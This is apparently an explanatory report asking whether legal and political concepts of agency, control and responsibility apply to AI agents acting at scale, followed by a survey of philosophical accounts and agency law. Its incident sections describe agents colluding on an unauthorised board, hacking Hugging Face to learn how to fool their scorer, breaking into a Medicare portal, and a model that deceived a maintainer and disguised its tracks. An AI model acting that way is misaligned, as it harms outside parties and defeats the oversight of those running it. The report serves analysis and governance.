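# Agency, control, responsibility and power: do the words of law and politics fit AI systems that act at scale?

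## The systems, the disputed words and two incidents that test them

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps and acts through tools such as a browser, code or credentials. A chatbot answers a question and stops, while an agent asked to find out what Australia spends on medicines will search, open pages, write and run small programs, read the results and try something else when a page has nothing useful. It often does this with nobody watching. Companies now run thousands of copies of such agents at a time.

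Law and politics use the words agent, intention, responsibility, person, control and power to describe who acts and who is behind the action. People first applied these words to one another and later extended them to companies, armies and states. Lawyers, philosophers and political theorists disagree about whether the words also fit AI agents. Some think they fit with small changes, some think they mislead, and several have proposed replacements. The question matters because courts and governments attach consequences to these words.

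Even a plain description of what an agent does can assume an answer to a disputed question. Engineers write that an agent "wants" or "believes" something, partly because they lack a shorter way to put it, but people disagree about whether such verbs are literally true. It helps to distinguish what an agent did (opened a file, sent a message), what text it produced while doing so, and what an observer concludes about its aims.

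### Models, instances and scaffolds

A *model* is the very large set of numbers that training produces. It does nothing until a computer uses it to turn text into more text. An *instance* is one running copy of a model, working on one task or conversation. A company can start ten thousand instances of one model within minutes, and each has information only about its own task unless something connects them. The *scaffold*, which engineers also call a "harness", is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. It determines whether an instance can open a browser, which standing instructions it works under, and which of its actions another program can block.

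This can sound like a technicality, but the scaffold changes behaviour a great deal. After OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026, OpenAI built a test of how prone a model is to compromise the computers around it. That tendency can fall more than a hundredfold, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), when the model runs with the scaffold and standing instructions of the public ChatGPT product. OpenAI has an interest in this result, since it makes the company's products look safe. But even a much smaller gap would make trouble for anyone who wants to call "the model" reckless or well behaved. What has the disposition is a model in a scaffold, and two different companies may have supplied them. (How many agents there are when one model runs in many scaffolds is a problem of its own.)

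An AI agent usually involves three parties. The *developer* builds the model, the *deployer* puts it into service, and the *user* gives it a task. When a bank buys a model for its help desk, the developer is an AI company, the deployer is the bank, and the user is the customer who types in a complaint. Each knows things the others don't. The developer knows how it trained the model, the bank knows which accounts the agent can reach, and the customer knows what she meant by her request. Much of the legal argument about AI agents is about how to split the blame among them.

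### Acting at scale

Agents that act at scale pose a less familiar problem than a single agent that makes a mess, which is much like a bad contractor. *Acting at scale* means that many copies act at once, in many settings, faster than people can follow, and behave in similar ways.

An online shop with forty people answering complaints can run four thousand copies of an AI system on the day after Christmas and almost none a week later. An agent with authority to issue refunds can issue nine hundred of them before the manager has finished reading the first alert. In one afternoon, the same model may draft a lease for a landlord, sort patients' messages for a clinic and rank job applications for an unconnected warehouse. If one instance misreads a clause in a standard insurance form, the others will probably misread it too, whereas a thousand human clerks would make different mistakes and some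 would read the clause correctly.

AI systems are unusual in that many copies of one model may act alike. Their reach and speed have precedents, since large organisations already act in many places through many people, and trading firms already act faster than anyone can follow. Law and politics usually rely implicitly on differences between people. A corrupt order sooner or later reaches a clerk who won't carry it out, and judges have different blind spots. If a single model does the work of all the clerks, that protection may be gone. The evidence from July 2026 on how alike the copies are is less clear than it first looks.

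### What a category does

A legal category sorts facts to determine their legal consequences. A court needs the word "employee" to settle who pays when a warehouse worker drops a crate on a passer-by, even though his work can be described without it. The category also determines which facts the court looks for and which it can ignore.

Suppose a small freight company tells its AI agent to find cheaper fuel. The agent gets into a rival's private price list and copies it, and the rival loses a contract as a result. Nobody at the freight company asked the agent to do this or knew that it had.

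If a court treats the act as a product failure, it will ask whether the agent was defective. It will consider whether the developer tested the agent properly, gave buyers fair warning, or could have built it more safely at a reasonable cost. If the court finds a defect, the developer pays, whatever the agent "meant" to do.

The court could instead treat it as the act of an employee. In most legal systems, an employer is liable for wrongs its staff commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful. The claim would then be against the freight company, and the lawyers would use the agent's instructions as central evidence in arguing whether getting into a price list was part of the job of finding fuel.

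If the court treats what the agent did as the act of a person, the agent itself is responsible for the wrong. The court then has to ask what the agent knew and intended, and find something it can take from the agent, such as money or a liberty. The freight company might blame the agent and avoid liability.

The facts are the same each time. The defendant changes, and so does the evidence that the rival has to bring.

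Political categories work similarly, though their consequences are looser. Saying that an official has power over a town implies, among other things, that she owes the residents reasons for her decisions and that they may want a way to remove her. Saying that a minister controls the police implies that the minister should resign if officers riot. So two people can agree about everything an AI agent did and still disagree about how to categorize it, because they disagree about which consequences should follow. They may also disagree about whether those consequences make sense for an AI agent, since there seems to be little point, for example, in fining something that owns nothing.

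### July 2026: the break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets that users share. In the second week of July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent gets a program with a known weakness and must use that weakness to fetch a hidden piece of data, the "flag". OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks, with fewer safeguards than its public products have, to see what the models were capable of. It intended each agent to work alone and without internet access.

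Containment failed. The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and one person from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to OpenAI for six days. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI says the agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data.

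The software test ended in an attack on an outside company partly because many of the tasks were probably impossible. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that came up on the board. The agents rarely gave up and instead looked for ways to cheat. Many soon got the flag illegitimately, but they believed that the automatic scorer would also check how they had got it. On METR's reading, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the test did not check how agents got the flag, and the attack gained them nothing.

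Others have described the motive differently. In late July, Fortune (2026) described the agents as looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets, and quoted Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". OpenAI's August account still lists the search for ready-made solutions as a primary driver, alongside concern about the scorer. These views overlap, but OpenAI and METR emphasised different motives even though both had the agents' "chain of thought", the running text that a model produces as it works through a task. Investigators of human wrongdoing never get such a record.

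The same text contains something like scruples. METR concludes that the agents recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical, but joined because they thought it would help the board's research and were generally inclined to help their peers. OpenAI describes one agent that wrote "We should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm" and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as authorisation and continued. Some agents stayed out altogether, and one of them called what it saw on the board "clearly unethical".

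About 95% of the attacking agents were instances of a single research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and nearly all the rest were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is public. METR counted 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack, and over 90% of them quickly joined in. Their shared training may explain this, but so may contagion, since the agents were reading one another's messages and those that had found their way to the board were usually already looking for a way around their tasks. Agents with different training might also have acted alike in those conditions, so the figure alone can't separate the two explanations. The copies also didn't all play the same part. A single instance sent about a tenth of all the work assignments on the board during its active periods, and of 30 agents that METR picked at random, nine had at some point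 received work that traced back to it.

METR acknowledges several limits on its evidence. OpenAI set the dates under investigation, supplied the data and had the right to redact non-public information, though METR writes that OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions except where the text notes it. The three investigators had about 1,300 transcripts to review, most of them extremely long, so they gave much of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. METR found mistakes in these agents' work and expects that it missed others. It adds that reconstructing the week of agent activity would have been infeasible in the time available without them, which shows what "faster than people can follow" means in practice.

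OpenAI calls what happened "dangerous actions that no human directed", a phrase that slightly understates the company's own part, judging by its timeline. An agent left the first message for other agents on 12 May, during training, and in late May an internal team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access. On 5 July OpenAI opened a security incident after the agents' activity had caused an outage. The repairs wiped the board as a side effect, but the people leading the response didn't know that the board existed, and the tests resumed. By 8 July the agents had a new board. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI also has a system that monitors chains of thought, but it wasn't running on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the system would have alerted its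 security team more than a day before the breach.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose agents were behind it. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July and announced it the next day.

### June 2026: the Medicare statistics portal

A smaller break-in had taken place about three weeks before that, and apparently nobody noticed at the time. In an internal test, OpenAI had set an agent to research public spending on medicine. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australia’s Medicare Portal, Government Launches Probe* (2026) reports that Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, called this "a benign task". Services Australia, the agency that administers the country's public health insurance scheme, Medicare, ran a public website where researchers could look up Medicare spending. The agent sought information from this website and broke in when it didn't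 get it.

Australia's Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, gave the official statement in New York on 24 September (*Press conference*, 2026, transcript). He said that the agent had gained unauthorised access and opened both public and non-public files, and that so far nobody believed it had reached personal information. In its notice to the agency, OpenAI gave slightly more detail, mentioning parts of internal program files and settings, a list of files, and a small test file that the model had created on the server. Marles judged the impact "relatively minor" and the incident "very serious", which seems about right. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) notes that this could be the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

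Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) is the source for the wording of OpenAI's notice. It draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister later released to parliament. It places the break-in between 4 and 5 am on 19 June, Australian eastern time. That was still 18 June in California, which probably explains why other reports give the earlier date. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, after a review that covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September, OpenAI emailed a Services Australia address for public tip-offs. Staff first saw the message a day and a half later and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email was sent. OpenAI attributed its own delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's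 *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Albanese also wanted to know why the government's systems had failed to detect the breach.

The accounts differ on how the agent behaved at the three other government sites it visited. Marles said that it had dealt with them as a member of the public might. But according to the timeline in Information Age, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one of them, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, before it turned to the Medicare portal. If that is correct, the agent sought restricted data at two sites and took it from the second, which is harder to dismiss as a single slip.

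The people involved described what happened in quite different terms. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes Albanese as saying the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer", which is how one talks about a person. Marles spoke of unauthorised access "albeit in an unintended way", without saying whose intention he meant. OpenAI said "our models took actions we did not intend". The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026) reports that the company apologised a few days later and promised an Australian task force to prevent future attacks. The government had by then set up its own taskforce, whose work includes examining whether anyone committed an offence and whether existing law suits such cases.

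### What the incidents leave open

In both incidents OpenAI built the models, ran them and set the tasks, so it was developer, deployer and user at once. These are cleaner test cases than most because they aren't complicated by contracts between three companies, yet the ordinary questions are still hard to answer.

The actor in the Hugging Face incident could have been the particular instance that sent a command, the 700 instances that worked together, the one model behind nearly all of them, or OpenAI, whose computers they ran on. The Medicare case seems to involve a single agent, yet OpenAI speaks of "our models" in the plural.

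In its sentence about actions that it did not intend, OpenAI attributes the actions to the models and denies that the company intended them. This leaves open whether the models did. There is no sign that anyone at OpenAI wanted Hugging Face attacked or an Australian website opened. The agents at Hugging Face produced plans, reasons and even objections, and anyone who denies that they meant anything has to explain what those texts are. But a one-word message from another agent was enough to make an objection disappear, which is hard to explain if the agents did mean what they did.

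OpenAI apologised to Australia, but a company can apologise without admitting liability, and it's unclear how far hacking laws apply when no person meant to break in.

It is also hard to say who was in control. OpenAI could stop the test runs, and it began to do so on 19 July, when an alert finally set off a wider investigation. Until then it didn't know that there was anything to stop. Some would say that OpenAI had control during that time but exercised it badly, while others would say that it had no control at all.

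Who held power over whom? On the board, some agents assigned work to others, and "recruiters" pushed agents with little left to lose into experiments that could ruin those agents' runs. OpenAI had power over all of them, at least formally. It also had a kind of power over the Australian government, which learned of a break-in at its website only when OpenAI chose to write to it. Did the agents hold any of this power, or did OpenAI hold all of it?

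## Agency as the capacity to act towards goals

Saying that the agents attacked Hugging Face, and not just that OpenAI's computers did, assumes that something in those computers could act. Philosophers call the capacity to act towards goals *agency*. (Lawyers also use the word for a relationship in which one party acts on behalf of another.) Philosophers disagree about what the capacity requires, and today's AI agents have it on some accounts but not on others.

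It helps to try each account on the same cases. A thermostat turns on the heating when a room gets cold, but hardly anyone would call that an action. Most people talk as though a firm itself signs contracts and closes factories, though some philosophers think only its staff do. The hardest case is the group of about 700 AI agents that attacked Hugging Face together, because people have no settled way of talking about such a group.

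### Acting for a reason

The standard account of agency takes human action as its model. Elizabeth Anscombe, a British philosopher, argued in 1957 that an action is intentional if a "Why?" question about the person's reasons applies to it. A man who opens a window can say that the room was stuffy. If someone asks him why he is humming and he hadn't noticed that he was, the question doesn't apply. Donald Davidson, an American philosopher, later argued that a reason pairs a "pro-attitude", such as a desire, with a belief, and that the pair both makes sense of the action and causes it (summarised in Fourie, 2026, *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*). The man opens the window because he wants fresh air and believes that an open window will let some in.

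The agents at Hugging Face seem to fit this account well. On METR's reading, they had a belief about what the scorer checked and a desire to fool it, and the belief and desire together led to the attack. They also wrote down answers to the question "Why?". But Davidson requires that the reason cause the action, and a written reason may not be the real cause. *Agents Without Agency* (Timaite and Castelle, 2025) notes that it is trivial to get a model to explain itself afterwards, and that such explanations have a dubious relation to its earlier outputs. The agents in July wrote much of their reasoning before they acted, which is better evidence of the cause than a later explanation, but doesn't prove it.

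An older worry is whether a program can believe or want anything. The agents probably had beliefs if a belief is whatever plays the right part in producing behaviour, but probably had none if belief requires a conscious mind. The standard account doesn't decide between these views, so what it implies for AI agents depends on an unsolved problem in the philosophy of mind.

A firm is harder to classify than a thermostat, which has no reasons to give. Peter French argued in 1979 that a corporation's internal decision structure, made up of an organisation chart and rules for what counts as a corporate decision, turns the intentions and acts of many people into a decision of the company. Manuel Velasquez replied that a corporation's actions always originate in its members. He argued that only the members have minds in which intentions literally reside, and that when we say a firm intends something,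 we are speaking "as if" it did.

The 700 agents had a message board, work assignments and recruiters, but apparently no rules that made a message the group's decision. Some took direction from peers that nobody had given authority. So the group probably fails French's test. It fits better with Michael Bratman's theory that individuals can act together without a group mind when their plans interlock. Agents that divide up an attack seem to fit it, provided that each has plans in Bratman's sense.

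### Functional accounts

In 2004, Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders proposed defining agency by features that an observer can check, rather than by mental states. A system is *interactive* if it and its environment affect each other, *autonomous* if it can change its own state without an outside trigger, and *adaptable* if its experience can change the rules by which it operates. Fourie describes these three features as progressively more demanding.

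An ordinary thermostat is interactive but hardly autonomous or adaptable. An AI agent is also interactive, and it is autonomous in this sense because it can take hundreds of steps after a single instruction. Its model is not adaptable during a task, since it stays fixed and learns nothing from the work. But an instance can adapt if its scaffold lets it keep notes, because it can record that an attempt failed and work differently from then on. A firm easily meets all three conditions. The 700 copies plausibly meet them too as a group, since what some of them posted on the board changed what others did.

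Christian List, a philosopher who works on group agency, gives a definition with more structure. In his 2021 article on groups and AI, an intentional agent has

- representational states, which encode how things are;
- motivational states, which encode how it would like things to be;
- a capacity to interact with its environment on the basis of both.

The agent that broke into the Medicare portal fits the definition fairly easily. It kept a record of what the website had returned, it kept pursuing a task, and it had tools. The definition doesn't require an agent to be conscious or to choose its own goal. This suits current systems, whose goals come mostly from the people who operate them, as *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2026) observes.

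A thermostat also seems to fit this definition. Its sensor encodes the current temperature, its setting encodes the target temperature, and its switch acts on the difference. List's argument about firms, courts and states might exclude it. He thinks they really are agents because our social-scientific theories represent them as pursuing goals and couldn't otherwise make sense of their behaviour. We can make sense of a thermostat from its wiring diagram, without representing it as pursuing a goal.

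The same test makes it hard to count the 700 copies as a single agent. They shared findings on the board and pursued a common project, so the group had something like representations and aims. But METR could explain the attack agent by agent, by what each one read on the board and was inclined to do. If that explanation is complete, we don't need to posit a further agent made up of all 700. It may not be complete, because the copies played different parts, and a division of labour is easier to describe for the group as a whole.

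Chai and Railton treat agency as a matter of degree. They list seven capacities that a system can have to varying extents: representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning and self-monitoring, learning, and autonomy. A motion-sensitive light switch has almost none of these. A robot vacuum that maps a room and checks the floor for dust has a little more, and so does a sponge larva, which swims towards light and finds a place on a reef to settle. The thermostat presumably belongs near the light switch. Chai and Railton also allow that an organised group can consist of agents and be capable of agency itself, which covers the firm and could cover the 700. A graded account like this seems the most sensible of the functional ones, but it gives little help to a court that has to decide whether something acted.

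### Agentic profiles

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, use the idea that agency comes in degrees to build a tool for regulators. Their *agentic profile* scores a system from 0 to 5 on each of four scales and doesn't require it to have humanlike mental states. Three of the scales are *autonomy*, the capacity to act without outside direction; *goal complexity*, how intricate a goal the system can form or pursue; and *generality*, the range of tasks it can handle.

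| Level | Autonomy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | acts only as its principal dictates | has no goal | can do no task |
| 1 | does one automated task; the principal directly oversees the rest | pursues one goal fairly directly | masters one task, such as a single game |
| 2 | does a range of tasks while the principal stays ready to take over | pursues one goal through a more complex sequence of actions | masters a set of closely related tasks |
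| 3 | does most tasks alone but needs the principal for critical decisions | breaks a goal into subgoals and pursues them fairly directly | works in domains that call for different abilities |
| 4 | does everything alone in certain circumstances; the principal oversees the exceptions | balances and sequences many subgoals, some of them hard | handles most domains of human thought |
| 5 | does everything without oversight or control | also generates goals without limit and interprets vague ones | handles every human cognitive task |

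The remaining scale, *efficacy*, measures how far a system can affect the world. It combines the size of the system's effects (none, constrained, intermediate or comprehensive) with the kind of environment it acts in. A simulated environment is sealed off from the world. In a mediated environment, the system affects the world only through people, and in a physical one it acts on material things directly. A system that only observes scores 0 in every environment. Constrained effects score 1 in a simulated environment, 2 in a mediated one and 3 in a physical one, and each step up in size adds a point.

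The April 2025 paper rated four systems, most of which are now of historical interest: AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go; ChatGPT-3.5, a plain chatbot; Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an early model that could use tools such as a browser; and Waymo's self-driving car. This report adds the last row, which applies the paper's scales to what METR and OpenAI reported about July 2026.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
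|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Hugging Face agents | 4 | 3 to 4 | 4 | at least 3 |

The agents worked for days without human input, which would suggest a 5 for autonomy, but OpenAI could shut them down once it knew what they were doing. They pursued a chain of subgoals that nobody had given them, all of which served the assigned task. That looks like a 4 for goal complexity, since a 5 would require goals that aren't limited to serving an assigned task. The incident mostly shows their skill with software and their ability to organise one another, so 3 is a minimum score for generality.

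Efficacy is harder to score. The agents acted on another company's server with no person in between. The server is not a simulation, but it is hardly a "tangible object" of the kind that defines a physical environment. The scale has no proper place for online environments like this, although most AI agents now act in them. If the internet counts as a mediated environment, as the paper mostly treats it for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the score is 3. Based on how lasting the effects are and how much they harm other people, though, 4 seems fairer.

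The agents' efficacy would have been 1 or 2 if they had been isolated as OpenAI planned. The score then rose, though the models had not changed. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel expect an agent's profile to change with its tools and deployment, and they offer the efficacy scores only as a rough guide in advance. A regulator who rated these agents in June would still have been wrong about their efficacy, which mattered most in this case.

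A thermostat scores 1 for autonomy, goal complexity and generality, but 3 for efficacy, because it acts on a physical room. Its efficacy score is the same as Claude 3.5 Sonnet's and higher than AlphaGo's. A firm is hard to score because the autonomy scale measures independence from a principal, and it isn't obvious who a firm's principal is. The profile also describes one system at a time, so 700 copies have the same profile as one unless someone rates the group separately. The paper suggests adding speed and scale of impact to the efficacy scale, which would help.

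*Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) instead proposes measuring agency by preference rigidity, independent operation and goal persistence, with legal ceilings on how much of it a system may have. A system can rank high on one of these dimensions and low on another. In July the agents persisted with their tasks, but at least one of them dropped an objection very easily. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, criticise prevailing definitions for relying mainly on autonomy and goal-directedness, and argue for a minimal notion that is open to inspection.

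### Fourie's eight kinds of agency

A profile describes how much agency a system has but not what kind. In a typology published in August 2026, Fourie sorts agency into eight kinds by its nature (moral or legal), mode (individual or collective) and locus (human or non-human).

| Kind of agency | Example | Status according to Fourie |
|---|---|---|
| individual, moral, human | an adult who answers for her conduct | conventional |
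| individual, legal, human | an adult who signs a contract | conventional |
| collective, legal, non-human | a corporation that sues a supplier | conventional |
| collective, moral, human | a nation that bears guilt for a war | contested |
| collective, legal, human | a people that owes reparations | contested |
| collective, moral, non-human | a corporation with moral duties of its own | contested |
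| individual, legal, non-human | an animal or an AI system that answers in law | controversial |
| individual, moral, non-human | an AI system that is morally to blame | controversial |

Fourie uses "legal agency" to mean the ability to create, change or end rights and duties through one's actions, whether or not one intended to. This differs from legal personhood, which is only the status of being able to hold rights and duties, and which a newborn has. Moral agency concerns inner motives, and for this he draws on Kant's distinction between the outward form of people's dealings and their reasons for acting.

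Fourie separates the two because moral agency sets a very high threshold, and he thinks it unlikely that any AI system meets it. Something can fall short of moral agency and still act with legal consequences. He wants to allow for that possibility because of cases such as one that the UK's AI Security Institute reported in August 2026. During a security test, Anthropic's Mythos 5 model invented several identities, tried to talk a software maintainer into approving malicious code, and altered its earlier activity to look harmless when challenged. Where no particular human decision explains such behaviour, he suggests that the law might one day treat the system as a legal agent, in addition to holding developers, owners and deployers responsible.

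The proposal is modest, and the separation seems right. But the July incident supports it less than one might expect, because there was a company to hold responsible. The newsletter AI Frontiers warns that future attacks may be harder to trace to anyone. Fourie's extra layer would matter more in those cases, although an untraceable system would also be hard to bring to court.

The typology sorts agents into kinds but doesn't define an agent, so it can't be used to decide whether the thermostat is one. The firm is uncontroversially a legal agent, though its moral agency is contested. As a non-human collective, the 700 copies fall under the same legal heading as the corporation, which Fourie calls conventional, yet oddly any one copy alone would be a controversial legal agent. The group has none of the features that make corporations conventional, such as registration, property or an address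 for legal notices. The heading "collective, legal, non-human" therefore needs to be divided before anyone applies it to groups of AI agents.

### The objection from living things

Enactivists hold that minds and agency arise from the way living things sustain themselves. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) use this approach in *Transforming Agency* to argue that large language models, which underlie today's AI agents, are not agents.

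1. An agent does things by itself, guided by goals or norms.
2. To do things by itself, a system has to produce or sustain itself, and so mark itself off from its surroundings (*individuality*).
3. Its norms have to come from what it needs in order to keep existing (*normativity*).
4. It has to be the source of its dealings with its surroundings, and not merely react to them (*interactional asymmetry*).
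5. Language models fail on individuality and normativity, and meet the asymmetry condition only in part.
6. So language models are not agents.

A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets all the conditions. It builds its own membrane and chemistry, which makes sugar good for it and poison bad for it, and it moves accordingly. People build and maintain a language model and train it towards a target they chose, and nothing happens to the model if it fails. Barandiaran and Almendros call it an "interlocutor automaton", or a library that talks.

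They accept that functionalists can easily count language models as agents, so the dispute is about the second and third premises. A functionalist will ask why it matters where a goal came from, since a soldier who carries out an order acts even though someone else chose the goal. The enactivist can answer that the soldier has a life of his own, in which obeying or refusing matters to him. That difference is real, but it seems to have more to do with what is at stake for the soldier than with whether he can act.

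The fifth premise is now slightly out of date. Barandiaran and Almendros granted that memory, planning and tools make a model less passive, but they also wrote that models never notice their own mistakes unless prompted. In July, however, one agent paused over the attack of its own accord. The agents also replaced their message board after losing it, which looks slightly like self-maintenance. But the board was a tool, and no agent's existence depended on it, so an enactivist need not count replacing it as self-maintenance.

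The thermostat isn't an agent on this account, and neither are the 700 copies. Surprisingly, a firm might be. It replaces its staff, earns the money that keeps it going and can go bankrupt, and the account allows for a network of habits that sustains itself as a body does. The enactivist conditions pick out something real about living and lifelike things, but if a bakery can meet them and a system that breaks into servers can't, they are a poor guide to what can cause harm in pursuit of a goal.

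### The objection from social relations

Timaite and Castelle, who draw on sociology and anthropology, think all the accounts above make the basic mistake of treating agency as a property that an individual or a group has.

1. Agency involves flexibility, meaning the ability to control what one does, to design it for a purpose and to foresee how others will react.
2. It also involves accountability: others praise or blame the agent, recognise its right to do certain things, and hold it to duties.
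3. Accountability exists only between parties.
4. So agency is not a property that one can find or measure inside a system, and it makes no sense to say that AI has "more" of it each year.
5. People don't consistently hold AI systems accountable in this way.
6. So today's AI agents have no agency.

They support the second premise with studies of how people in different cultures assign agency to one another. They also examined six definitions of agents from AI research in the 1990s and found that only one included any element of accountability. They criticise Kasirzadeh and Gabriel for building uncritically on such definitions. For the fifth premise, they ask whether a user would blame an AI agent, expect it to answer for itself, or give it a gift and expect one back. They suspect that companies stand to gain from calling their products agents, since blame may then shift from the company to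 the product. They call this "agency washing".

The warning about blame is sound even if the theory is wrong. One objection to the theory is that attributions can be mistaken. People curse a car that won't start, but that doesn't make it an agent. A dictator who answers to nobody, meanwhile, still acts. Barandiaran and Almendros, who agree that language models aren't agents, also refuse to let social convention decide what counts as one. Timaite and Castelle could reply that the dictator's subjects blame him silently, but a hermit acts with no one around to blame him. It seems better to treat flexibility as the capacity to act and accountability as a standing that others grant. Both matter, and an AI agent can be flexible without having that standing.

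On the relational account, a firm is an agent because people sue it, fine it and expect it to keep its promises, and a thermostat is not. The 700 copies assigned one another work and took messages from peers as permission, and at least one condemned what it read on the board. They therefore had something like duties, entitlements and blame among themselves. Timaite and Castelle expect the agency of AI systems to become coherent only when humans consistently hold the systems accountable or the law does so, which implies that the copies couldn't confer agency on each other. Their view also implies that a legislature could make the same copies agents by passing a statute, without changing their software.

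## Agency in law: acting on behalf of someone else

In law, agency is a relationship, so a system can pursue goals however cleverly and still be nobody's agent. A woman who sends someone to sell her car or bid at an auction wants the deal to bind her as if she had made it herself, and the law of agency determines when it does. Judges developed its rules over centuries, and many of them address problems that people now have with AI agents, such as a helper who overspends or secretly takes money from the other side. But the judges had people in mind, who agree to do the work and have something to lose if they do it badly.

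The standard American statement of these rules is the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of judge-made law that courts often follow. Section 1.01 defines agency as a *fiduciary* relationship, meaning that one party must put the other's interests ahead of its own. The relationship exists when

- the principal shows that she wants the agent to act for her, and the agent shows that he agrees;
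- the agent is to act on the principal's behalf;
- the agent is to act subject to the principal's control.

In agency law, control means the principal's right to instruct the agent. She needn't watch every step. The agent can change the principal's legal position, for example by signing contracts that bind her or running up debts she has to pay.

### A cheap flight, bought by a person

Suppose a traveller asks a helper to book a cheap flight to Lisbon in May. One website sells a seat for $290 and another sells the same seat for $320, both without refunds. A refundable ticket costs $410. The helper buys the $320 ticket from the website, which pays a commission on each sale, and a month later the traveller has to cancel the trip. This report is concerned with the case where the helper is an AI agent and the commission goes to its developer, but the legal doctrines are easier to understand if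 the helper is a human travel agent who keeps the commission himself.

Whether the travel agent was allowed to buy a non-refundable ticket depends on his *actual authority*. This covers whatever he reasonably understands his customer to want, including things she never spelled out. Lawyers call the unstated part *implied authority*. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, give the example of someone who may spend up to $100 to get a document delivered by ten the next morning. He can reasonably choose a $95 courier over a $75 one with a worse record, but if he spends $150, he must pay the extra $50 himself. Cheap fares are usually non-refundable, so the travel agent probably had authority to buy one. He probably wouldn't have had it if the customer had mentioned that her mother was ill and she might need to cancel.

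Suppose she had privately told him to buy only a refundable ticket. The website may still be able to hold her to a nonrefundable one because of *apparent authority*. An agent's acts bind the principal, even without her permission, if her own conduct leads an outsider to reasonably believe that he may act for her. She might have created that belief by letting him book through an account in her name for years. She would then owe the website the fare and have a claim against him. If he had neither permission nor apparent authority, the website could sue him for its loss, since the law treats an agent as guaranteeing that he has the authority he claims.

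Taking the commission is a separate wrong. The traveller asked for a cheap flight and got one, so she may have no complaint that the agent exceeded his authority. But he spent $30 of her money to earn a commission, and the duty of *loyalty* bars an agent from profiting from his position unless the principal agrees. She can claim the $30 and probably the commission too. The duty is useful because nobody can list in advance every way an agent might serve himself.

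*Disclosure* protects the seller. If the travel agent names the traveller as the buyer, the contract is between her and the website, and he is not a party to it. If he never mentions her, the website can treat him as the buyer and sue him for the fare. This matters mainly when the buyer pays later rather than at once, for example after reserving ten seats.

The travel agent might also hand the booking to a colleague at another firm, who picks the wrong Tuesday. The colleague is a *subagent*, someone an agent appoints to do part of the principal's work. An agent needs the principal's permission, or at least the appearance of it, to appoint a subagent, and is responsible to the principal for what the subagent does. So the traveller can claim from the travel agent for the mistake, leaving him to take it up with his colleague.

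### The same flight, bought by software

Most of this doesn't apply if an AI agent buys the ticket. According to a comment to section 1.04 of the Restatement, a computer program can't be an agent or a principal. It is an "instrumentality" of the person who uses it, and if it malfunctions, even in a way nobody foresaw, the consequences for that person are the same as with any other instrument. In law, the traveller has bought her ticket with a tool, as she might have bought it by telephone.

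American contract statutes use the word "agent" for some computer programs. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (1999), which nearly every state has adopted, defines an *electronic agent* as a program that someone uses to start an action or respond to electronic records without human review. Two of these programs can make a binding contract even if no human knew of the terms. Under the federal E-Sign Act (2000), a contract doesn't fail merely because an electronic agent took part in making it, as long as the program's action is legally attributable to the person to be bound. Other law determines when the action is attributable to that person.

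An electronic agent has no authority of its own that it could exceed, and it owes no loyalty. The traveller is therefore probably stuck with her $320 ticket, as she would be if a human had bought it. But if she had asked for a refundable ticket and the software had ignored her, she would have no claim against it, and agency law gives her no obvious claim over the commission. She has a principal's obligations but few of a principal's protections. She can still turn to consumer law, whatever the company's terms of service allow, and her bank. Riedl and Desai point out that card companies can often reverse a purchase that the buyer thinks her agent had no authority to make. This is a safeguard, but a website that received a valid order from her own account would have good grounds to contest the reversal, and she can't dispute an overpayment that she never learns about.

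### Agency law as a list of things that go wrong

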